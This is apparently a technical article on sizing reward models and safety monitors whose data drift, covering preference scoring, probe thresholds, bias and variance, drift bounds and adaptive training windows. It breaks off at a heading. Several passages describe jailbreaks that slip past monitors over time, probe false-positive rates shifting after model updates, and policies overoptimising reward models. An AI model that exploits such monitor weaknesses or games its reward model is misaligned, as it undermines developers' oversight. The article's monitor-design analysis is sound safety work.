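# Choosing model capacity for reward models and monitors when their data drift

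## What reward models and monitors do, and how their data change

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A monitor is a classifier used after release. It takes in what users type, what the language model writes, or the language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), and it flags cases that call for action, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers build both from examples that people or other models have labelled. The labels are expensive and often wrong. The reward model and the monitor stay in use while users bring new topics, attackers find new tricks, the language model changes, and people revise their idea of a good answer.

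Anyone building a reward model or monitor has to decide how large or flexible to make it. When the data don't change, the standard statistical advice is to allow no more flexibility than the number and quality of the labels can support. That advice is harder to apply to reward models and monitors because their data drift, and because builders rarely start from scratch. They usually start with a very large network that has already learned to represent text.

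### From pairs of answers to a score

Most chatbot requests have no reference answer to check a response against. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Developers therefore show a rater a prompt and two answers, and the rater picks the better one. Each record in the dataset holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

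Turning these picks into scores takes a statistical model, and the usual choice is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a hidden score r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose a. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

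The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the same for any shift that depends only on the prompt. A raw score of 7 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If another answer scored 5, the formula converts the difference of 2 into a predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

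Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For each pair it computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and nudges the model to lower it. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose a and 1.31 if the rater chose b. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the nudge is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected). This weight is 0.27 if the rater chose a and 0.73 if the rater chose b. A mistaken pick therefore changes the model most when the model had ranked the pair correctly and with confidence. Mistaken or arbitrary picks are a normal part of the data. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, task wording, uneven expertise and disagreement about values among the influences on preference labels.

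Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer called the head. The head multiplies each number in the network's final representation of the text by a weight and adds up the results to give one score. The large network beneath the head is called the backbone. Backbones in use range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, while a linear head has only thousands of weights.

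In ordinary reward-model training, developers use the labels to adjust both the backbone and the head. This can mean training many billions of weights, whereas training only the head on the same backbone can mean training a few thousand. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers most often pass through the data only once, to avoid overfitting (fitting the quirks of one dataset).

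Once built, the reward model scores answers written by the policy, which is the language model being trained. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### What a monitor returns, and how it errs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. As is typical, the language model processes the prompt, then the monitor computes a score from the activations of a middle layer and compares it with a threshold, τ. If the score is above τ, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue its answer. The researchers prefer to use a probe as the monitor, which is a small classifier trained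 on the activations of the model it monitors. Other developers use a guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe, which takes far more compute to run.

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it misses. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives a million benign prompts and a thousand harmful ones a day, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%. The monitor catches 950 of the harmful prompts but also raises 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Kramár and colleagues therefore choose the threshold τ by minimising a weighted sum of the two rates that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Keeping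 both rates low is hard in their domain because an attacker's request can look very much like one from somebody defending a network.

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a test of a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using kinds of attack data that were left out of the probe's training. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. At 0.9, it caught 59.5%, with a false positive rate of 3.7%. The same probe produced both detection rates, so a detection rate without the matching false positive rate is close to useless for comparing monitors.

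### Capacity, bias and variance

Capacity is the range of functions that a model can fit. Learning theory measures it with the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that the model can sort into two groups in every possible way. A straight line on a page has d = 3 because it can separate three points (not in a row) however they are labeled, but no arrangement of four points allows this. A linear classifier that takes in 4,096 activations has d = 4,097. With 4,000 training examples, it can fit any labels, even random ones, barring coincidences in the data. A linear model can therefore have high capacity relative to the number of labels, which is the comparison that matters here. The parameter count is also an unreliable measure of capacity, because a sine wave with a single adjustable frequency can sort any number of suitably placed points in every possible way.

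The reason to care about capacity is a piece of algebra. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of model to each. At any given input, the expected squared error of the prediction against a fresh label splits into three terms:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the average of those fitted models and the truth, and it comes from using a model too restricted to match the truth. Variance is the spread of the fitted models around their average, and it comes from fitting chance patterns in one sample. Noise is the scatter in the labels, which no model can remove.

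A small example shows the tradeoff between bias and variance. Suppose the true curve is y = x², and the data are ten evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 (−0.9, −0.7 and so on), each with random noise of variance 0.25 added to its height. We fit the data with a straight line, which has two coefficients, and with a polynomial of degree 9, which has ten and so passes through every noisy point exactly. The line has bias because it cannot bend, while the polynomial has none because it can represent x² exactly. For fits of this kind, the variance, averaged over the data points, is the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by the number of points.

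| Fit | Points | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 0.084 | 0.050 | 0.134 |
| Degree 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.089 | 0.005 | 0.094 |
| Degree 9 | 100 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With ten points the wrong model wins. With a hundred the flexible one wins easily, because more data shrink variance and leave bias where it was. Cleaner labels have the same effect as more of them: cut the noise variance to 0.01 and the degree-9 polynomial is ahead with only ten points, at 0.010 against 0.086. (Between the points, and above all near the ends, the ten-point polynomial swings much further from the truth than the table shows.)

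Textbook illustrations of overfitting compare polynomials of different degrees. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) shows the training error falling as the degree rises and reaching zero at degree 9. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) compares degree-8 and degree-3 polynomials on noisy data generated from a degree-3 curve. The traditional lesson, in the words of the 2022 paper, is to use a model "not more expressive than necessary".

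Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that a degree-9 polynomial can pass through any ten points but disputes that this is a reason to choose a less flexible model. He keeps the flexible polynomial and adds a penalty on its coefficients that grows with their degree, so that the fit stays simple unless the data support a more complex one. He then compares a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order one, and a 15th-order one with the penalty on three problems of differing complexity, with training sets of many sizes and 100 fits in each case. The penalised polynomial matched or beat both of the others throughout. It has the same nominal capacity as the unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, but its effective capacity, meaning the range of functions that training in fact reaches, is much lower when data are scarce and grows as they accumulate. Penalties, early stopping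 and pretraining all affect effective capacity, so a reward model with billions of adjustable parameters need not behave like the degree-9 curve through ten points.

Reward models and monitors mostly train on a logarithmic loss, not the squared loss used in the example. Under logarithmic loss, the split of the error into two sources takes a different form, but the sources keep the same meaning. A more serious limitation is that everything so far, including Wilson's comparison, uses test data from the same source as the training data.

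### Two kinds of drift

A model's data depend on which inputs x arrive, described by p(x), and on which label y is correct for a given input, described by p(y | x). Input drift (or covariate shift) is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct label. In the polynomial example, input drift means that new points arrive around x = 2, where neither fit had any data, and concept drift means that the curve itself has moved. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) lists "concept drift" among its keywords but formally assumes that the label of a given prompt never changes, so it studies input drift in the sense used here.

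New users and new topics are the most obvious sources of input drift. People ask for different things as they learn what a chatbot can do, and they use different formats. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to very long ones, even though a prompt's length doesn't change whether it is a request for an attack.

New attacks are a form of input drift that attackers cause deliberately. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and did not update it. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Part of that timeline is reconstructed, since they sampled many of the jailbreaks in proportion to their votes on a website where users shared them, but the upward trend fits what security researchers had already seen with malware.

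The most reliable source of input drift for a reward model is the training of the policy it scores. Raters compared answers from an early version of the policy. Training then shifts the policy toward higher scores, and its answers move away from the region where the comparisons were collected. Zhao points out that the optimised policy can also change which comparisons people make in future, so that the next round of labels describes a different population of answers from the last. All this can happen within a single training run, without any change in the outside world.

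An upgrade of the monitored model is harder to classify. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) took linear probes with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts, replaced the underlying language model with an updated version, and ran the same prompts again. The false positive rate at least doubled or at least halved in 11 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But the probe's AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one) never changed by more than 0.0058. The updates had shifted the scores of benign prompts relative to the fixed threshold while largely preserving the order of the prompts. The false positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in eight of the nine tests in the first phase but only three of the nine in the second, which used a different set of updates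 and also differed in how the model processed the prompts.

The prompts and their correct labels stayed the same in that experiment, but the probe's inputs drifted because they are activations, which changed with the upgrade. An upgrade can even cause concept drift for a probe, if a pattern of activations that used to accompany harmless prompts now accompanies harmful ones. A guard model that takes only the user's text as input avoids this problem.

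Concept drift proper comes from the people who define the labels. A company may hire new raters or rewrite their instructions, and Lambert stresses that the instructions and the interface shape the preferences raters record. For monitors, the equivalent is a change in the content rules. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives two common reasons why safety classifiers fail in use: the traffic changes, or the company deploying the classifier wants different rules from the ones the classifier learned in training. A rule change takes effect on a known date, so it is at least easy to notice.

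What people want can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share was 17.1%. The rise was 1.90 points a month within the same voters, so a change in who votes does not explain it, though the researchers tracked voters by network address, an imperfect stand-in for a person. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

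However, the ranking held steady, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in 2024. A reward model trained purely on comparisons, where only the gap in scores matters, would have missed most of this change without performing any worse, but a classifier trained on labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would have gone out of date.

Real change is easy to confuse with noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same question between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. A model should follow the participants who seem to have shifted to a simpler way of deciding, but average out the changes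 of those who wavered with no pattern. A single reversed answer looks the same in both cases, and a flexible model will fit either one.

In the polynomial example, more data reduced the variance, but data take time to collect. If the curve moves in the meantime, the oldest points no longer describe it, and discarding them raises the variance again. How flexible should the trained part be, given the number of labels, how noisy they are and how fast the curve moves?

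## How drift changes the balance between bias and variance

The right flexibility for the trained part of a reward model or monitor depends partly on how far back its training data go. Suppose training uses only the m most recent labelled examples, called the window.

### Bias, sampling error and drift error

Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, consider a model trained on a window of past data and split the amount by which it does worse today than the best possible rule into three parts that add up exactly. Bias is the gap, on today's data, between the best rule in the chosen class of models and the best possible rule. Drift error is how much worse the rule in the class that would fit best given unlimited data from the window's periods does today than the rule in the class that fits today best. Sampling error is the further loss from having only m noisy examples from those periods.

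For a classifier, error means the share of inputs it gets wrong. Bias depends on the class of models and on today's data, so the length of the window doesn't affect it. Sampling error is at most of order √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension of the class. Quadrupling the window therefore halves it. (In the polynomial example the variance fell faster, in proportion to 1/m, because that example measured squared error.)

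The drift error depends on the drift rate Δ, how far the data distribution moves between one example and the next. One way to measure it is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If Δ is 10^(−6), the probability of an event such as "a user asks about malware and the rater marks the request as harmful" changes by at most one in a million per example. An example that is k steps old comes from a distribution at most kΔ away from today's. The examples in the window are about m/2 steps old on average, so the window as a whole is at most about mΔ/2 away.

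Old data stop helping because each additional example reduces the sampling error by less than the one before but adds the same amount of drift error. With d = 10 and Δ = 10^(−6), adding one example to a window of 1,000 reduces the sampling error by 5 × 10^(−5) and adds 5 × 10^(−7) of drift error, so the reduction is a hundred times larger than the increase. In a window of 100,000, one more example reduces the sampling error by only 5 × 10^(−8), a tenth of the drift error it adds.

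### The best window and its error

Setting the unknown constants to 1, the part of the error that depends on the window is

E(m) = √(d/m) + mΔ/2.

The best window is the one where lengthening it slightly changes nothing, so the derivative is zero:

−½ √d · m^(−3/2) + Δ/2 = 0.

Rearranging gives m^(3/2) = √d / Δ, and therefore

m = d^(1/3) Δ^(−2/3).

Putting this m back into E(m) gives a sampling error of (dΔ)^(1/3) and a drift error of half that, so the total is

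E = 1.5 (dΔ)^(1/3).

This error depends on capacity d and the drift rate only through their product. Doubling d raises the error exactly as much as doubling the speed of the drift, and if the drift becomes eight times as fast, the error doubles unless d falls to an eighth of its value. The error also no longer goes to zero as the archive of labels grows, because labels older than the best window are of no use.

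Δ is the drift per labelled example, not per day, so a team can reduce it by labelling faster. If the team labels eight times as many examples a day, Δ falls to an eighth of its value and the error halves. The best window then holds four times as many examples but covers half as many days.

Here is the formula at Δ = 10^(−6) for a small class with d = 10 and a large one with d = 1,000, leaving out bias:

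| Window m | Drift error | Sampling error, d = 10 | Total, d = 10 | Sampling error, d = 1,000 | Total, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.316 | 0.321 |
| 21,500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.216 | 0.226 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.503 | 0.032 | 0.532 |

Before counting bias, the small class does best with about 21,500 examples and an error of 0.032. The large class needs 100,000 examples and still has an error of 0.15, so its total error is lower only if its bias is lower by more than 0.118.

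Slower drift favors the large class. If its bias is lower by 0.05, it is better only when 1.5 Δ^(1/3) (1,000^(1/3) − 10^(1/3)) is less than 0.05, which requires Δ below about 7.7 × 10^(−8). At that drift rate its best window holds roughly 550,000 examples, so the developer would also need that many labels. The top row of the table shows the case of a developer with only 10,000 labels, where drift contributes 0.005 and nearly all the harm to the large class comes from the shortage of labels.

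Suppose that bias falls as 1/d, where d is the model's size. The total error is then 1/d + 1.5 (dΔ)^(1/3), which is smallest at d ≈ 1.68 Δ^(−1/4). The best size therefore falls slowly as the drift rate Δ rises, and drift must become sixteen times as fast to halve it. At Δ = 10^(−6), the best d is about 53, with a total error of 0.075, compared with 0.132 for d = 10 and 0.151 for d = 1,000. These figures illustrate the formula using invented values for the bias and the drift rate, and are not measurements of a real system.

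### What theorists have proved, and what noisy labels cost

The cube-root rate dates from the 1990s. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proves that a learner can keep its probability of a mistake within ε of the best function in a class of VC dimension d if the drift per example, in total variation, is of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)). It also proves that, in general, no learner can do this if the drift is faster than order ε³/d. Setting the drift per example, Δ, to ε³/d and solving for ε gives (dΔ)^(1/3). *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1998) removes the logarithm, so the two bounds match up to a constant factor. These results allow noisy labels and a class that doesn't contain the true rule, but they require a limit on the drift at every step.

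Total variation can overstate the problem, because it counts every change in the data, including changes that affect no model's accuracy. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) replaced it with the discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any rule in the class. If the examples are independent, the loss is bounded, the discrepancy from one step to the next is at most Δ, and the class's complexity term shrinks as √(d/m), then the rule that best fits the last m examples has an excess error of at most a constant times (dΔ)^(1/3), plus Δ.

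Their drift term is (m + 1)Δ, about twice the mΔ/2 used above, because drift can both make the rule chosen in training look better on old data than it is today and make today's best rule look worse. Replacing mΔ/2 with mΔ in the sum above shortens the best window by 37% and raises the error by 26%, but doesn't change the exponents.

The rate is better when the labels are perfectly clean. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study pure concept drift, where the inputs come from a fixed distribution and only the correct rule changes. Every label is correct when it is given, and the class always contains the correct rule. They report Long's result that a learner in this setting can keep its error below ε if Δ is of order ε²/d, which gives an error of order √(dΔ). Barve and Long found the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the rule is fixed and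 only the inputs drift.

If labels are always correct, a single contradiction is enough to reject a rule, and a rule that is wrong on a share ε of inputs disagrees with a label about once in every 1/ε examples. If labels are noisy, a contradiction may be the rater's mistake, so the learner has to tell apart two rules whose mistake rates differ by ε, which can take on the order of 1/ε² examples. The sampling error with clean labels is therefore about d/m (ignoring logarithms) rather than √(d/m).

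Without label noise, minimising the error d/m + mΔ/2 gives a window of m = √(2d/Δ) examples and an error of √(2dΔ). At Δ = 10^(−6) and d = 10, the window is about 4,500 examples and the error is 0.0045, compared with 21,500 examples and 0.032 with noisy labels. At d = 1,000, the error is 0.045 without noise and 0.15 with it. Noisy labels require a longer window, which includes older data that drift has made less reliable. Preference labels are clearly noisy, as the changed answers in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study showed.

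Helmbold and Long (1994) proved in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* that, even with clean labels, no algorithm for learning linear classifiers can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it has.

### Changes that cost less than the formula suggests

Using the sum √(d/m) + mΔ/2 assumes that all movement in the data is harmful and that the harm is proportional to the size of the movement. Brock and Nagler show that both assumptions can be too pessimistic when the model predicts a number and the loss is squared error. Squared error is almost flat near its minimum, so a slightly outdated coefficient increases the error only in proportion to the square of its displacement.

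Suppose the best coefficients of a linear model with p inputs move steadily by κ per example. A window of s examples leaves the fit out of date by about κs, which adds κ²s² to the error. The sampling error is about p/s. Balancing the two gives a window of order (p/κ²)^(1/3) and a squared error of order (pκ)^(2/3). With p = 10 and κ = 10^(−6), that is about 21,500 examples and an error of 0.0005. A bound based on discrepancy adds κs in place of κ²s², and so it recommends only about 3,200 examples and guarantees an error of 0.003. A developer who followed it would throw away 85% of the useful data. (These errors are in squared units and can't be compared with the error rates in the table.)

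Some kinds of drift leave old data as relevant as before. If raters become sloppier but their average judgement of each answer stays the same, the best predictor doesn't change. The same is true of input drift when the model class contains the true rule and the old inputs were varied enough to identify it. Discrepancy rises in both cases, so a developer who used it to set the training window would discard useful data.

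That result on input drift depends on the model class having no bias. In the polynomial example, the true curve was y = x² and the inputs lay between −1 and 1, where the best straight line is flat. If the inputs move to the range from 1 to 3, the best straight line has a slope of 4, although the curve hasn't changed. The old line is then badly wrong, while a class that contains x² could keep the same rule. A simple class has a smaller sampling error, but its bias can cause drift error when the inputs drift in a way that would otherwise be harmless.

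More capacity can also increase the drift error. Brock and Nagler simulated a smoothly drifting curve and fitted it with histograms, which predict one constant value in each of q equal bins. Adding bins reduced the bias and raised the sampling error, but it also raised the drift error, because finer bins captured more of the detail that was changing. For a fixed window of s examples and a curve with limited steepness, the number of bins that balances bias against sampling error grows as s^(1/3), so eight times as much data justifies twice as many bins. When drift error also grows with q, the best number of bins is smaller than this balance gives. Brock and Nagler conclude that the window and the model size should generally be chosen together.

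### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

A developer rarely knows Δ. Estimating it directly is hard too, because in this setting each moment supplies only one example. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, avoid the problem by asking only whether doubling the window would help. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a window of r = 1, the latest example.
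2. For every rule in the class, compare its error rate on the last r examples with its error rate on the last 2r, and record the largest difference.
3. If that difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is an upper limit on the sampling error at r examples, double r and repeat step 2.
4. If it is larger, stop and train on the last r examples. Stop too when the archive is too short for another doubling.

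Doubling the window from r to 2r examples reduces the sampling error S(r) by a known amount. The drift error it adds can't exceed the true difference between the two windows, so doubling is safe if the measured difference is small. If the measured difference is too large to be sampling noise, the distribution must have moved substantially within the last 2r examples.

The comparison in step 2 sounds impossible for a class with infinitely many rules, but for a classifier it reduces to a single training run. The developer takes the last 2r examples, flips the labels of the newer half, and finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on the result. If nothing has changed, a rule that does well on the older half does badly on the flipped half, and its two error rates add up to about 1. If the correct labels have all reversed, one rule can fit both halves and the sum is near 0. The largest difference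 equals half of 1 minus the sum, so error rates of 45% on each half give 0.05. (The shortcut requires that the class also contain the reverse of every rule in it.)

In the running example with d = 10 and Δ = 10^(−6), suppose the drift always goes in the same direction and S(r) is √(d/r). The difference between windows of r and 2r examples is then rΔ/2. At r = 65,536 the difference is 0.033 and the threshold is 0.049, so the window doubles. At r = 131,072 the difference is 0.066 and the threshold is 0.035, so the algorithm stops. It trains on 131,072 examples with an error of about 0.074, about 2.3 times the best possible 0.032. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the error is always within a constant factor of the best this kind of bound allows for any window, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case.

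A learner that adapts its window to the data can do far better than one that sets it from a known Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a case where the labels in two small regions flip back and forth, so the distribution moves by Δ at almost every step but stays within Δ of today's distribution. A window based on Δ alone gives an error of order Δ^(1/3). The adaptive algorithm keeps the whole archive, and its error approaches order Δ as the archive grows. Raters who waver around a settled opinion would produce this kind of drift.

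Higher capacity makes the adaptive test less sensitive. The difference in step 2 cannot exceed 0.5, so the test can't detect anything until 4S(r) falls below 0.5. With S(r) = √(d/r), that takes more than 64d examples, which is 640 for d = 10, 64,000 for d = 1,000, and about 262,000 for a linear classifier on 4,096 activations. Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is also computationally hard for many classes. An approximation can be used instead, but if it may be off by a factor of α, the guarantee worsens by a factor of order α².

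The threshold is also built for the worst case. In *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, Mazzetto (2024) instead estimates the sampling error from the data, for the simpler task of tracking how often each of many categories occurs. His method doesn't need to know the number of categories and can handle new ones, so it would suit a service tracking the topics of its traffic. When labels are clean, Hanneke and colleagues use an easier approach, extending the window for as long as some rule in the class makes only a few mistakes on it. This doesn't work with noisy labels, because noise alone produces mistakes.

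Adjusting a monitor's threshold takes less data than retraining the monitor, because the developer estimates only one number, such as the score that 99% of benign prompts fall below. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) finds that the best window for estimating such a cut-off is of order Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error is of order Δ^(1/3). Neither depends on the model's capacity. At Δ = 10^(−6), the window is around 10,000 examples and the error is around 0.01. The paper's adaptive method comes close to this error without being given Δ.

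### Giving old examples less weight

A window counts every example fully until the day it drops out. The alternative is to keep all the examples and give the older ones less weight, which is also a natural way to discount old preferences. The number of examples then overstates how much information the model has. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same variance:

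n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

When all examples have equal weight, the effective sample size is the number of examples. If one of 100 examples has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 4.

The most common scheme multiplies the weight by a factor γ for each period that passes, so the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on. Over a long history, Σw = 1/(1 − γ) and Σw² = 1/(1 − γ²), which gives

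n_eff = (1 − γ²) / (1 − γ)² = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) periods.

With weekly periods and γ = 0.95, the effective sample size is 1.95 / 0.05 = 39 weeks of data. A team that collects 500 comparisons a week has the equivalent of 19,500, however many years its archive covers.

The weighted average age of the data is γ/(1 − γ), or 19 weeks, the same as in a plain 39-week window. Under steady drift, the two schemes therefore have about the same sampling error and drift error. Ten weeks after a sudden change, however, data from before the change make up 74% of the plain window and 60% of the total weight under discounting. After 39 weeks, the plain window contains none of this old data, but it still carries 14% of the weight under discounting.

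Brock and Nagler (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* that the size of the model, d, should follow the effective sample size, n_eff. Lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the effective sample from 39 weeks to 9, so d has to fall by a factor of more than four to keep √(d/n_eff) constant. A developer who discounts old data faster but keeps the same model ends up with one that is too flexible for its data.

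The same paper covers sudden breaks, such as a change in the content rules on a known date. Discarding all the data from before the break isn't always best. Suppose a linear model with p = 10 has 1,000 examples from after the break, and the break moved the correct predictions by 0.2 on average (as a root mean square). With constants set to 1, a window of s examples has a squared error of 10/s + 0.2² × (1 − 1,000/s)², where the expression in brackets is the share of the window that predates the break. Training only on the new data gives an error of 0.0100. The best window has 1,143 examples, 143 of them old, and gives 0.0094, an improvement that is hardly worth the effort. But if the break moved the predictions by less than about 0.07, using the entire archive gives the lowest error under this formula, at least until more new data arrive.

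### What the bounds leave out

The classical bounds hold for every possible data distribution, so they describe the worst case. *A Theory of Universal Learning* points out that such a bound can only trace the upper edge of all the learning curves (plots of error against the number of training examples) that different data sources could produce. A particular monitor may do much better on its own traffic, and the gap between the bound and its actual error may be larger for a flexible model class than for a simple one. The 0.118 above is the difference between two such bounds, so it can't show that a given large model will have higher error than a given small one.

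The bounds also assume that fresh labelled examples keep arriving from the drifting distribution, with the newest only one step old. This is roughly true of a monitor whose operators label a sample of each week's traffic, but not of a reward model in the middle of a training run, when nobody is labelling the policy's new answers. No choice of window helps the reward model, because the data that would correct it don't exist yet. The theory also treats drift as independent of the model, whereas attackers and policy training both exploit the model's mistakes.

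The VC dimension, d, is the least satisfactory part of this analysis for large pretrained networks. At Δ = 10^(−6), the error bound 1.5 (dΔ)^(1/3) reaches 0.5, no better than guessing between two labels, when d is about 37,000. A linear head on 4,096 activations stays under that limit, with a bound of 0.24. For a network with billions of weights, using the parameter count as d gives a bound well above 1, which carries no information. Developers still get useful reward models by fine-tuning such networks on modest numbers of labels, because the networks' effective capacity is much lower than their parameter count.

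## When simpler models are more robust and when they are not

Credit scoring provides a more practical argument for small models than the worst-case bounds do. Lenders predict from an application form whether the applicant will repay, but they don't find out for years, and by then the pool of applicants has changed.

### The last gains are the first to go

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that a simple model captures the broad differences between the classes, and that each refinement captures a finer detail of the training data and adds less accuracy than the one before. When the population changes, the broad differences are more likely to persist than the fine details, so a complex model tends to lose its extra accuracy.

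Hand illustrates the diminishing returns with d measurements that each have correlation τ with the target and correlation ρ with one another. Together they explain dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ) of the target's variance. If both correlations are 0.5, the first measurement explains 25%, the second adds 8.3 percentage points, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.5. Each measurement predicts the target equally well on its own, but the later ones mostly repeat information from the earlier ones.

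Hand picked ten real datasets at random and compared the lowest published error rate for each with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with straight boundaries. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. On the Segmentation dataset, for example, guessing gives an error rate of 76%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%.

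He then compared two classifiers on drifting data from a large British bank. The data covered 92,258 personal loans taken out between 1993 and 1997, with 17 predictor variables for each customer. Hand trained a linear discriminant and a decision tree (a series of splits on the variables) on every second customer among the first 5,000. Without retraining either model, he tested both on alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The tree started with the lower cost of errors, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so a bank that waited to see which training customers repaid would only start using the model at about that point.

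Hand reports that the tree's lead over the linear model shrank, but doesn't claim that the linear model overtook it. This is a reason to doubt that the tree is worth the trouble, not evidence that it does harm.

Wrong labels add to the case for simplicity. Suppose a share δ of the labels in each class are wrong, and let r be the true odds that an input is harmful. Hand shows that the odds in the labelled data are then

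r* = (r + ε) / (εr + 1), where ε = δ / (1 − δ).

With 5% of labels wrong, true odds of 20 to 1 appear as 9.8 to 1. With 10% wrong, the apparent odds can't exceed 9 to 1, so a monitor that learned them exactly and flagged only prompts above 10 to 1 would flag nothing. Hand adds that the flattened odds make the boundary harder to estimate, and that this affects the finer terms of a complex model most.

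### The replies to Hand

In *Comment*, one of four replies the journal published, Friedman (2006) interprets the results on the ten datasets differently. The linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of them, and nearly six times as many on Segmentation. If every error is equally harmful, as when a post office misdirects a letter, the ratio of errors is the relevant comparison.

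Friedman also denies that older methods resist drift better than modern ones. Fitting the training data less closely protects a model from drift, and modern methods have an adjustable penalty for this. But developers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a test. The held-out part comes from the same period as the rest, so the chosen penalty is too weak for data that will drift, and Friedman recommends a heavier one.

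In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepts this advice but points out that a developer who has no idea how much extra penalty to apply has no reason to expect a heavily penalised modern method to beat a simple one. Friedman also had in mind science and engineering, where the laws behind the data are fairly stable, while Hand had in mind lending and fraud. Monitors that face attackers are closer to fraud detection.

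Diminishing returns from added model complexity are common but not guaranteed. Stine (2006), in his *Comment*, constructs four predictors that all have the same weak correlation with the target. One of them explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three explain 24%, and all four explain 100%, because their errors cancel when added together. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, reports that a second level of splits in decision trees improved accuracy less than the first on most of 15 real datasets, but more on four of them. On one of these four, accuracy was 52.2% with no splits, 66.1% with one level and 86.9% with two. Holte recommends starting with the simplest rule and trying a more complex one only if it proves inadequate.

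Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, suggests fitting a linear model first and then fitting a tree to its errors. Most of the prediction comes from the linear model, which is more stable, and this limits the damage when the tree goes out of date.

### Rules with almost nothing to fit

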